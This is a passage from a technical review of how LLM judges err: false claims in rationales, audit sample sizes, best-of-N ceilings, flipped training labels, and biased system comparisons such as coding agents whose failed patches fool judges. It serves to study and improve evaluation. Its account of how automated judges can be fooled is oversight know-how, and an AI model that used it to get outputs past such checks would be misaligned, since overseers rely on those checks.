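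The two conversations in each pair differ in wording throughout. If the flaw were the only difference, a judge could find it by comparing the texts line by line, without understanding why it was a flaw.

### What tools add

Chess is a useful test for claim-checking because software can determine whether many statements about a position are true. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluent comment on a chess move that contained errors in two of its three main claims. An existing LLM judge rated the comment 4.9 out of 5, despite having a reference commentary and a chess engine's analysis.

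Their alternative, ACT-Eval, splits a comment into claims and each claim into smaller parts. GPT-5.4 then checks the parts with more than 15 chess tools, which can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a sequence of moves or get an evaluation from the engine. In one example, a commentator wrote that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an advance along the e-file. The tools confirmed only the first part. The queen didn't attack b4, and a pawn blocked the file.

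ACT-Eval counts a claim as correct only if every part is true. It also checks any stated relation between the parts, such as "because", which can be lost when a claim is split. Under this rule, a claim with more parts is more likely to fail, so two studies that split the same rationale differently can report very different rates of false claims.

Even with the tools, GPT-5.4 still has to use judgement to choose the right one and interpret the result. The accuracy score also leaves out purely strategic claims that no tool can settle. On the factual claims, ACT-Eval agreed with human reviewers about as much as the reviewers agreed with one another.

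A claim-checker, like a judge, can have a high overall agreement rate and still accept too much. Hebbar and colleagues avoid a similar problem when they score comments on the quality of a move. Because 224 of the 265 moves were sound, they use an F1 score that treats the bad moves as the cases to find, so a commentator that never criticises anything scores zero. An audit of a claim-checker should give separate error rates for the claims the checker accepts and the claims it rejects.

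Hebbar and colleagues also measured how much tools help models that write commentary. Of the checkable parts of GPT-5.4's claims, 22.0% were false without tools and 9.2% were false with them. The model was writing commentary rather than judging, but the result is relevant to judges because a judge's rationale also has to describe something accurately. The remaining errors suggest that access to tools won't eliminate misreports.

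Simpler tools are useful for ordinary text. A word counter would show whether A has 48 words, and a text search would show whether it contains "decisive". A checker could use these tools to catch both errors after the judge has written its assessment, but the judge could avoid the errors by running the same checks before writing.

### How many claims should a person check?

Human audits are the final safeguard, but small ones can rule out only high error rates. Suppose a person checks n randomly chosen claims and finds no misreports. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit can't exclude at the usual 95% level:

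p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Claims checked without finding a misreport | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Mohammadi gives a slightly higher limit of 3.6% for the judge that raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, because that calculation uses a two-sided interval.

An audit that finds no misreports in 100 claims can't rule out a misreport rate of 3% per claim. The LLM critiques that Sun and colleagues examined made about eight claims each. At a 3% rate, about 22% of rationales of that length would contain at least one misreport if errors were independent (1 − 0.97⁸).

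Rare faults make the uncertainty worse. Mohammadi considers a service in which 5% of runs are faulty. The step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its flags would be correct, compared with all of them if it never raised false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. A judge that misreads one response may make five false statements about it, so 100 claims from a dozen rationales provide less information than one claim from each of 100 rationales. An auditor should also sample claims that an automatic checker accepted, because the audit can otherwise miss false acceptances. The auditor should label these claims without seeing the checker's verdict, which can lead the auditor to repeat the checker's mistakes.

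Auditors need both what the judge received and the original record, because software may have removed something in between, as it did with Xia and colleagues' blank steps.

### When the reference label is at fault

A disagreement with the reference label doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors in answers by having a model change one important fact throughout the passages that answered each question. For example, a 48% rise in attendance in a women's basketball league became a 35% rise. Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google then answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three models judged the answers against the original passages.

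The reference label recorded whether an answer had adopted the planted claim. A verdict counted as a false alarm if the judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim. Over the 275 questions in the main analysis, judges flagged such answers in 209 of 1,087 verdicts, an apparent false alarm rate of 19%.

But the judges were told to flag *any* factual error, not just the planted claim. Of the 209 apparent false alarms, 176 concerned answers that refused, said that the evidence was insufficient or reported a conflict in it. An answer that says the passages contradict one another may be true of the altered passages but false of the originals, in which case the judge would be right to flag it even though the answer never mentions 35%.

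In a human review of 88 cases, 25 looked like false alarms, but none proved to be one. In those 25, the judges had found other real errors, the reference label was wrong about whether the answer had adopted the planted claim, or the case was unclear. The cases were chosen to cover different kinds of answer, not at random, so the review shows why the label and the judges disagreed but can't give a reliable false alarm rate. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, a rate of up to 11% would still be plausible.

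Selvam and Ghosh tested whether models go easy on their own answers. The model that had written an answer caught errors planted in it about as often as the other two models did, with a difference of −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 1.7). Letting a model check its own writing may therefore do little harm when it has the source and a definite error to find. However, the study tested answers to questions, and checking a judge's rationale is a different task.

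Comparing a response containing a planted error with its original makes a test less vulnerable to incomplete labels. *Time to REFLECT* confirmed only that the original lacked the intended error at the edited place, so the original may contain others. Any other errors would also be in the altered copy, and a judge that notices them should mark both versions down. Mohammadi avoids the problem by using a scripted agent whose clean runs are correct by design. Natural responses seldom come with a matching original or a guarantee of correctness, so someone has to read the response before counting a disagreement as a misreport.

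## What do judge errors do to a choice between responses?

A misreport affects a choice only if the judge would have chosen differently without it. In the invented example, when the judge wrongly records that answer A gives no dates, the error breaks a tie and A loses. If the judge instead wrongly says that B has 55 words but still prefers B, the error counts against the winner, so correcting it should only strengthen the preference. A misreport can also lead to the right choice by cancelling out another mistake.

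### Correcting the statement and judging again

The direct way to test whether a judge's false statement affects its choice is to correct the statement, ask for a new verdict and count how often the choice reverses. The correction should state the fact, such as "A dates all three causes", without hinting at which response is better.

As a control, a developer should also ask for a second verdict without any correction, because judges also reverse verdicts for no good reason. *Jagged Judges* (2026) put judges under six levels of pressure to reconsider. At the five milder levels, 56–63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the right answer. Suppose 60 of 200 choices reverse with the correction and 24 reverse without it. The misreports then account for a net 36 reversals, or 18% of the choices.

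No published study seems to have run this exact test, but several come close. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. The strongest of the ordinary language-model systems changed its decision in 65.0% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%. So at least a third of the rejections stood even when none of the stated reasons applied. In some of these cases the model may have found another genuine obstacle, but the result suggests that correcting a misreport would often leave the choice unchanged.

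*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the paper by Zheng and colleagues) replaced the whole response. For each of 493 rubric items, Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote one response meant to satisfy the item and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs, but some of the responses probably didn't satisfy or violate the item as intended.

*EnGRICH* corrects the judge during training. When all the judge's attempts at a pair choose the wrong response, it gets a list of key points that marks the ones it missed or misstated, and judges again. The prompt doesn't reveal which response is preferred or that the earlier choice was wrong, which stops the judge from simply switching. This is a good way to test whether corrections reverse a choice, although it corrects omissions and misreports together.

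Correcting a judge's factual error can also reverse its verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a Qwen3-14B judge accepted the answer "Chad" on the false premise that Chad's flag was a plain green rectangle. After a web search turned up Libya, the judge rejected the answer. In other cases, the search results contained the evidence but the judge still got the verdict wrong.

A judge may also accept a correction that is false. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the ID of a rental car. They gave four judges passages from the agent's history that contained the proposed value, including 59 values that were wrong. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted two. A second control should therefore use false corrections.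 If those reverse as many choices as true ones, the test is measuring the judge's tendency to accept any correction.

The form of the correction also matters. Some of the right values were defaults, which a tool uses when the user specifies nothing. Restating the default changed the judges' acceptance rates by at most about 6 percentage points. A sentence explaining why the default applied raised acceptance to 73–88%.

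An easier alternative is to sort changed verdicts by cause, as Brown and colleagues did after showing judges a false expert note. One of their categories covers verdicts that include a statement the judge's own observations don't support. For Claude Opus 4.7, 75% of harmful reversals fell into another category, so such statements were the main cause of at most a quarter.

### Keeping one of several responses

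The effect of wrong verdicts is easier to calculate. Suppose a share p of a model's responses is good, and the judge accepts good responses at rate t and bad ones at rate f. A response drawn from those the judge accepts is good with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 20% of responses are good (p = 0.2), and the judge accepts 90% of good responses (t = 0.9) and 30% of bad ones (f = 0.3). Out of 100 responses, it accepts 18 of the 20 good ones and 24 of the 80 bad ones, so only 18 of the 42 accepted responses, or 43%, are good. Generating 1,000 responses multiplies these counts by ten but leaves the percentage unchanged. Lowering f to 0.1 raises it to 69%.

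Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how quickly a system approaches this ceiling. If it generates N responses, submits a random one of those accepted and submits nothing when the judge rejects them all, its chance of submitting a good response is

[pt / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

| Responses generated | At least one is good | Good one submitted, f = 0.3 | Good one submitted, f = 0.1 |
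|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% | 69% |
| 64 | 100% | 43% | 69% |

When there is only one response, the judge makes the outcome worse, because it sometimes rejects a good response and there is no other to use instead. Iyengar found the same in data from a software-repair agent, where filtering single attempts through an LLM judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

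Invented merits raise f and invented faults lower t. The ceiling depends only on p and the ratio of f to t, so halving t has the same effect as doubling f. Either would lower the ceiling from 43% to 27%. If a judge rejects good responses, more samples can make up for it only if the judge never accepts bad ones.

This ceiling became a prominent concern in 2024, when *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, questioned whether weak models could match strong ones by trying repeatedly. The paper used programming problems, with a basic set of tests as the judge and a stricter set to determine which programs were correct. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their programs that passed the basic tests were wrong.

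Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for submitting a bad program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free. The formula partly explains this. If a good response is worth 1 and a bad one carries a penalty of c, submitting an accepted response is worth 0.43 − 0.57c on average in the example. That is negative once c exceeds 0.75, and the best policy is then to submit nothing. With f = 0.1, the break-even penalty is 2.25. The formula alone gives no reason to stop at, say, five attempts. That result comes from differences between tasks, because a task that needs many attempts is usually hard, so the response that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

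The false positive rate also depends on which model writes the responses. On one benchmark, Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because GPT-4o makes far fewer mistakes, so its accepted programs are still more often right even though its mistakes are harder to catch. A developer who switches to a different model needs to measure f again.

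### Shared errors and panels of judges

The 43% ceiling is based on the assumption that all tasks are equally hard and that the judge's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the model gets 40% of its responses right on half the tasks and none on the other half. The average p is still 0.2. The ceiling is 67% on the easier tasks. On the harder tasks, the judge eventually accepts a bad response every time, so the overall ceiling is 33%.

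Real tasks vary this much in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solved 27% of 128 mathematics problems on an average attempt. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Judges also repeat their errors. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats judgements as independent because the judge makes each one in a fresh context, and proposes majority votes to strengthen a weak judge. A fresh context stops one judgement from influencing the next, but the same model can still make the same mistake each time.

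Whether a panel of judges is worth paying for depends on whether the judges make the same errors. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three judges like the one in the example would accept 97% of good responses and 22% of bad ones, raising the ceiling from 43% to 53%. Nine judges would raise it to 72%. If every judge accepted the same 30% of bad responses, a panel of any size would leave the ceiling at 43%.

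Iyengar tested this on published verdicts from eight LLM judges, taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. The responses came from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the panel was useless:

| MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |

A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most judges share. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The share of questions for which a right answer was submitted rose by 1.2 percentage points with four responses to choose from and by 4.8 points with 64. In general, a panel lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance of bad responses by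 a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. A developer can check this on a few hundred labelled examples before paying for nine times as many calls.

Choosing the panel's members separately for each text may help. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict which of ten LLM judges would agree with human experts on a given text. The system then averaged the top judges' scores, weighted by their predicted reliability. These panels agreed with human rankings better than single judges or fixed panels did. Panels of about five to eight judges worked best, and larger ones did slightly worse. However, tests with scored responses show that better average agreement doesn't guarantee better choices between responses.

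### Choosing the highest score

Many systems have the judge score each response and then keep the highest-scoring one. This makes the quality of responses at the top of the scale matter more than the average quality of accepted responses, and a judge can be good overall but poor at the top of the scale.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The measure of success was

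recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice),

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. Recovery is 0% for a judge that might as well choose at random and 100% for one that always finds the best response. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, when guessing would give 25%.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset. Much of that came from giving lower scores on prompts that tend to produce worse responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs tied.

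On a set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 pairs with an obviously bad response, which inflates both recovery figures. In a smaller test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring when Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens used.

Using a better judge helped more reliably. On 500 of the prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 47.7%. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so these figures partly measure how closely each judge resembles the source of those scores.

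More candidates also give the judge more chances to overrate a bad one. *Time to REFLECT* found that judges were less accurate at picking a sound research record from among four to seven flawed versions than at scoring it against one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described how true quality can rise at first and then fall as a system uses an imperfect reward to pick the best of more and more responses.

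Newer experiments don't always reach that point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two LLM judges pick the best of up to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions, using a rubric written for each question. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen answers and may have shared some errors with one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, but the other judge also chose better answers in every setting. Detailed rubrics probably help because they spread out the candidates' scores and limit what the judge has to decide.

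### What flipped labels teach a model

Judge errors also matter when the choices become training labels for another model. Suppose a share q of careful assessors would prefer response X to response Y, and the judge flips each label at random with probability e. The share of labels that favour X becomes

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

With q = 80% and e = 0.25, that is 65%. X still wins, as it does for any e below one half, so with enough labels the model can still learn that X is better. But X's lead over 50% shrinks from 30 points to 15, so establishing it with the same confidence takes almost six times as many labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also limits e to below one half in its model of noisy labels.

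Systematic errors have a different effect. Suppose a judge reads numerals correctly but reports that a response "gives no dates" whenever the dates are written out in words, and that this flips the label in 25% of the pairs. X-type responses still win 65% of the time overall, as before, but the errors all fall on one kind of response. The preference for X-type responses drops from 80% to 20% in the affected pairs and stays at 80% in the rest. More data only strengthens the model's tendency to avoid writing dates in words. This judge and the random one can't be told apart by their average accuracy.

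If a developer knows the rate of random flips, the training method can compensate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on preferred and rejected responses. It replaces the usual loss L with

[(1 − e) × L(preferred, rejected) − e × L(rejected, preferred)] / (1 − 2e).

For the shares above, the same correction is (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e), which turns 65% back into 80%. The correction is safe only if the flips are random. For the judge that misreads written-out dates, it turns the false 20% into −10%, an impossible figure that pushes the model even further in the wrong direction.

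### Experiments on training

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and consistent errors by flipping labels in a set of human preferences. They used the labels to train Pythia 2.8B, a small and fairly old model. Trained with DPO on clean labels, it ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. With 40% of labels flipped at random, accuracy fell to 57.0%. When the flips depended on length, so that shorter responses tended to win, flipping just 10% of labels reduced accuracy to 51.7%, close to guessing. The researchers introduced these errors themselves, but an LLM judge with a consistent bias would produce the same kind of data.

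Random errors also do harm when the amount of data is fixed. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels used to train Mistral 7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO. The model's length-adjusted win rate on a benchmark of user requests fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. Their own method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens most under a small adverse change to the model. It scored higher, but fell by about as much, from 35.7% with clean labels to 27.8% with flipped ones. By the end of training, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth, so the weights were only a weak guide to which labels were wrong.

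*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of graded preference labels with random ones. The resulting reward models scored 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. Shifting the grades systematically did almost no harm. This is compatible with the results on length, because the shift made the grades miscalibrated without creating a false preference. If a judge adds one point to every score, the scores are wrong but the ranking stays the same.

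Zhang and colleagues trained models directly on an LLM judge's verdicts. The judge scored eight answers to each question against a rubric, and training reinforced the above-average ones. The researchers varied whether the judge wrote its critique of an answer before or after giving the verdict. Giving the verdict first produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons, while writing the critique first produced the best model or tied for best in only three.

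The advantage of giving the verdict first was clearest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5 3B. One model scored 0.346 on science questions when that judge gave its verdict first and 0.302 when it wrote its critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong critique can anchor the verdict that follows. If so, a misreport does more harm when the judge writes it before deciding. But they didn't check the critiques for false statements, and verdict-first judges also accepted more answers, which could have affected training in other ways. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the order made little difference.

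More accurate verdicts didn't always train better models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores from 0 to 10 gave better results than true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the scores matched the reference labels less often. This is partly because finer scores produce fewer ties. When all eight answers get the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them.

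### Judging both orders and discarding unstable pairs

Judging each pair of responses in both orders is an easy way to remove one source of error, the order in which the judge sees them. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports the accuracy of 50 judges before and after averaging over the two orders.

| Benchmark | Single order | Averaged over both |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 69.0% | 81.5% |
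| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| LLMBar | 48.3% | 45.6% |

LLMBar is the exception. It includes many pairs in which the worse response looks more impressive, and averaging can't correct a judge that prefers the worse response in both orders. Removing the influence of position may even have made that preference more consistent.

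Instead of averaging, a developer can discard every pair on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. In the planted-error tests in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, this would raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71% to 75% (61 out of 81) but remove a fifth of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdicts seldom changed, would gain only about one percentage point.

Keeping only the stable pairs removes errors that would have averaged out anyway, so all the remaining mistakes in GPT-4o-mini's labels are ones it made twice. Before training on these labels, a developer should read a sample of the stable pairs and look for a pattern in the mistakes, such as the same misreport recurring with one kind of response.

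### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that abstains when it is unsure can pass difficult cases to a person or a better-informed system, but its uncertainty is hard to detect. Landesberg tested rules for choosing which prompts to send for a reference label. A small gap between the top two scores was a weak signal. Disagreement between repeated judgements, or a wide confidence interval, worked better but captured only 26% of the benefit of an ideal rule. Landesberg found that choosing prompts at random was a strong alternative for low-stakes uses.

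Confident misjudgements are the main obstacle. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the Qwen judge's output described the false claim that Steve Carell had voiced a character as "a well-documented fact". A rule based on the judge's confidence would have accepted that verdict.

Developers can instead limit what the judge may decide. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose between four answers to each of 30 questions. With full control, it picked a correct answer to three of them. Always taking the first answer would have got four right, and a majority vote without a judge would have got six. When the judge could overrule the default choice only with evidence that passed a fixed check, the system got eight right. Thirty questions are too few to establish the size of the benefit. Comparing the judge's choices with always taking the first answer takes almost no extra work, and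 a developer who skips it may not notice that the judge is making the choices worse.

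## What do judge errors do to a comparison between systems?

Developers also use judges to compare systems, such as a new version of an agent and the current one. They run both versions on the same tasks and compare how many results the judge accepts. A judge can make many mistakes on individual responses and still rank two systems correctly, but a correct ranking is only guaranteed if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

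### How errors shrink or reverse a difference

Again let p be the share of a system's responses that are good, and t and f the rates at which the judge accepts good and bad ones (its true and false positive rates). The share it accepts overall, the judged success rate, is

q = pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p.

The difference t − f is the Youden index, J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad responses equally often. If t and f are the same for two systems, f cancels out when we subtract one judged rate from the other, so

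judged difference = J × true difference.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes (t = 0.9) and 20% of failures (f = 0.2), so J is 0.7. If the old system succeeds on 50% of tasks and the new one on 55%, the judge accepts 55% of the old system's responses and 58.5% of the new one's. The new system still scores higher, but the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, and detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many tasks. Graded scores can instead widen a gap. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code (2026)*, a judge and a human ranked pieces of code similarly, but the judge's scores showed a gap 2.8 times as large as the human's. That comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs.

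The order can reverse if the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose the new system truly falls to 45%, but its bad responses are more convincing, so the judge accepts 35% of them instead of 20%. The judge then accepts 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 59.75% of its responses. The new system appears 4.75 points better when it is 5 points worse. In general,

judged difference = J × true difference + δ,

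where J is the index for the old system and

δ = (change in t) × p + (change in f) × (1 − p),

with p the new system's true success rate. In the example, the true difference contributes −3.5 points and δ contributes 8.25. A rise in f from 0.20 to about 0.26 would have been enough to hide the decline.

A misreport can distort a comparison in the same way. The judge that overlooks dates written out in words will miss more dates in the new version's responses if the new version often writes them that way. If this lowers t from 0.9 to 0.8 for the new version, a true rise from 50% to 55% looks like a fall from 55% to 53%.

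*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation (2026)* points out that extra comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the estimate. With 10,000 separate tasks for each system, the 95% interval around the false gain of 4.75 points would run from about 3.4 to 6.1.

### Coding agents whose failures became more convincing

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much a judge's error rates change between real systems. The main data were 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real software issues and automatic tests decide whether each patch works. All 35 used the same simple framework, mini-SWE-agent, with different models, settings or releases. Before collecting any verdicts on these submissions, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash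 and GPT-6 Sol then judged the patches for 250 issues. They saw only the issue and the patch, and couldn't run the code.

The judges accepted many patches that had failed the tests. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-6 Sol's rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents.

Agents fail on different issues, which could explain some of this variation. To test this, Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among agents whose patches were for the same issue and had the same test result. If a judge's errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch worked, the real data should look like the shuffled data. For each of the three judges, none of 9,999 shuffles produced differences between agents as large as the real ones.

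Stronger agents benefited most from these errors. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight submissions that used another framework, OpenHands, though on the same 250 issues. A stronger agent's failed patches may look more like working ones, much as GPT-4o's wrong programs passed basic tests more often than Vicuna's in Iyengar's data. The agents' own claims of success can't be the cause, because the judges hadn't seen them. When Li showed the judges each agent's final message in a separate experiment, average acceptance of failed patches changed by less than two points.

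Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' fix. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. But this happened about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern. No human reviewers had yet checked the patches.

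On average, δ added 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain and shrinkage removed about 4, leaving an error of 2.8 points in the new version's favour. The judge and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons (three judges on 20 pairs). In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement that the tests didn't establish, and in the other three the tests established an improvement that the verdicts missed. In one of the eight, a newer release of the framework ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at higher effort. The change was −0.4 points on the tests (95% interval −5.2 to 4.4) and +9.6 by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts (3.2 to 16.0).

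No judge reported a clear improvement as a clear decline. But the tests found no clear declines among the 20 pairs, so these data can't show how often a judge would approve an upgrade that had made an agent clearly worse.

A judge that ranks a broad range of systems well can still be unreliable on close pairs. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score 25 customer-service agents and found a rank correlation of 0.94 with the agents' actual success rates. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time (95% interval 12–50%), compared with under 1% for wider gaps. Some of those errors may come from noise in the measured success rates. Averaging four judges left the error rate at 31%, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to rank pairs when the gap in judge scores was within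 the range of random variation cut the error rate to 15%.

### A reversal caused by a different standard

Li found one case where a judge's verdicts favored the worse of two systems and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. It occurred on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and by that measure GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three judges' verdicts also put GPT-4o behind, but exaggerated the gap. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

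The likely cause is a rule in the agents' policy against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in all of its conversations, an average of 7.4 times in each successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations. The benchmark's measure doesn't check for this, but Li prompted the judges to check that the agent had followed the policy.

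Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about 32% of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations and never cited the rule. Because it gave other reasons for most of the Claude rejections, the rule may not account for the whole reversal.

To the extent that it does, the judge read the responses correctly. Claude did break the rule, and the judge reported this in its rationales. The judge's definition of success differed from the benchmark's, and the developer has to decide what counts as success before measuring or correcting the judge's errors.

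Human ratings can differ from a benchmark's standard in the same way. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations. Of the conversations the raters found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample. LLM judges reproduced the satisfaction ratings well (a rank correlation of about 0.83–0.85), but this doesn't show whether they could recognise a completed task. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43–0.61, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03–0.07. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so random disagreement among the crowdworkers can't explain the difference.

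### Correcting a judged score

A developer who knows t and f can work backwards from the judged rate to the true one:

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

For the judged rate of 58.5%, this gives (0.585 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 55%, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

In practice, the developer has to estimate t and f from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty of those estimates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

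[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² t(1 − t)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of responses the judge assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the labelled set. Judging more responses shrinks only the first term. For the judge in the example and a true rate of 50%, labels on 100 good and 100 bad responses leave a margin of about ±7 points, however many other responses the judge assesses. Having people label 200 of the system's responses and ignoring the judge would give almost the same margin.

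In simulations with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw judged rate almost never did. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate how often six chatbots won human votes in Chatbot Arena, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

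The correction depends on the judge accepting good and bad responses at the same rates in the labelled set as in the test. The share of good responses can differ between the two, which is an advantage over some other methods. The human labels also have to be right. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)* explains, mistakes in them distort the estimates of t and f, and therefore the correction.

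### Why error rates from the old version made things worse

Estimating t and f once, on the old version, and reusing them for every new version can make comparisons less accurate. When Li did this on the 20 pairs of coding agents, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

The correction removes the shrinkage, but it also divides δ by the old version's Youden index. In the invented example, it changes the new system's score from 59.75% to 56.8%, while the true figure is 45%. The new system now looks 6.8 points better than the old one instead of 4.75, so the error in the comparison grows from 9.75 to 11.8 points. If the index were 0.25 instead of 0.7, the same δ would produce an error of 33 points. The median index for Li's judges was between 0.19 and 0.38. Shrinkage had also kept their uncorrected errors fairly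 small by partly cancelling δ, and the correction removed it.

Noise in the estimated rates explains some of the increase in error. When Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction still multiplied the error by 1.5–1.7, compared with about five in the real data. The increase also varied between judges. For Claude Opus 5.5, which assessed only part of the data because of an outage, the correction raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

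*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

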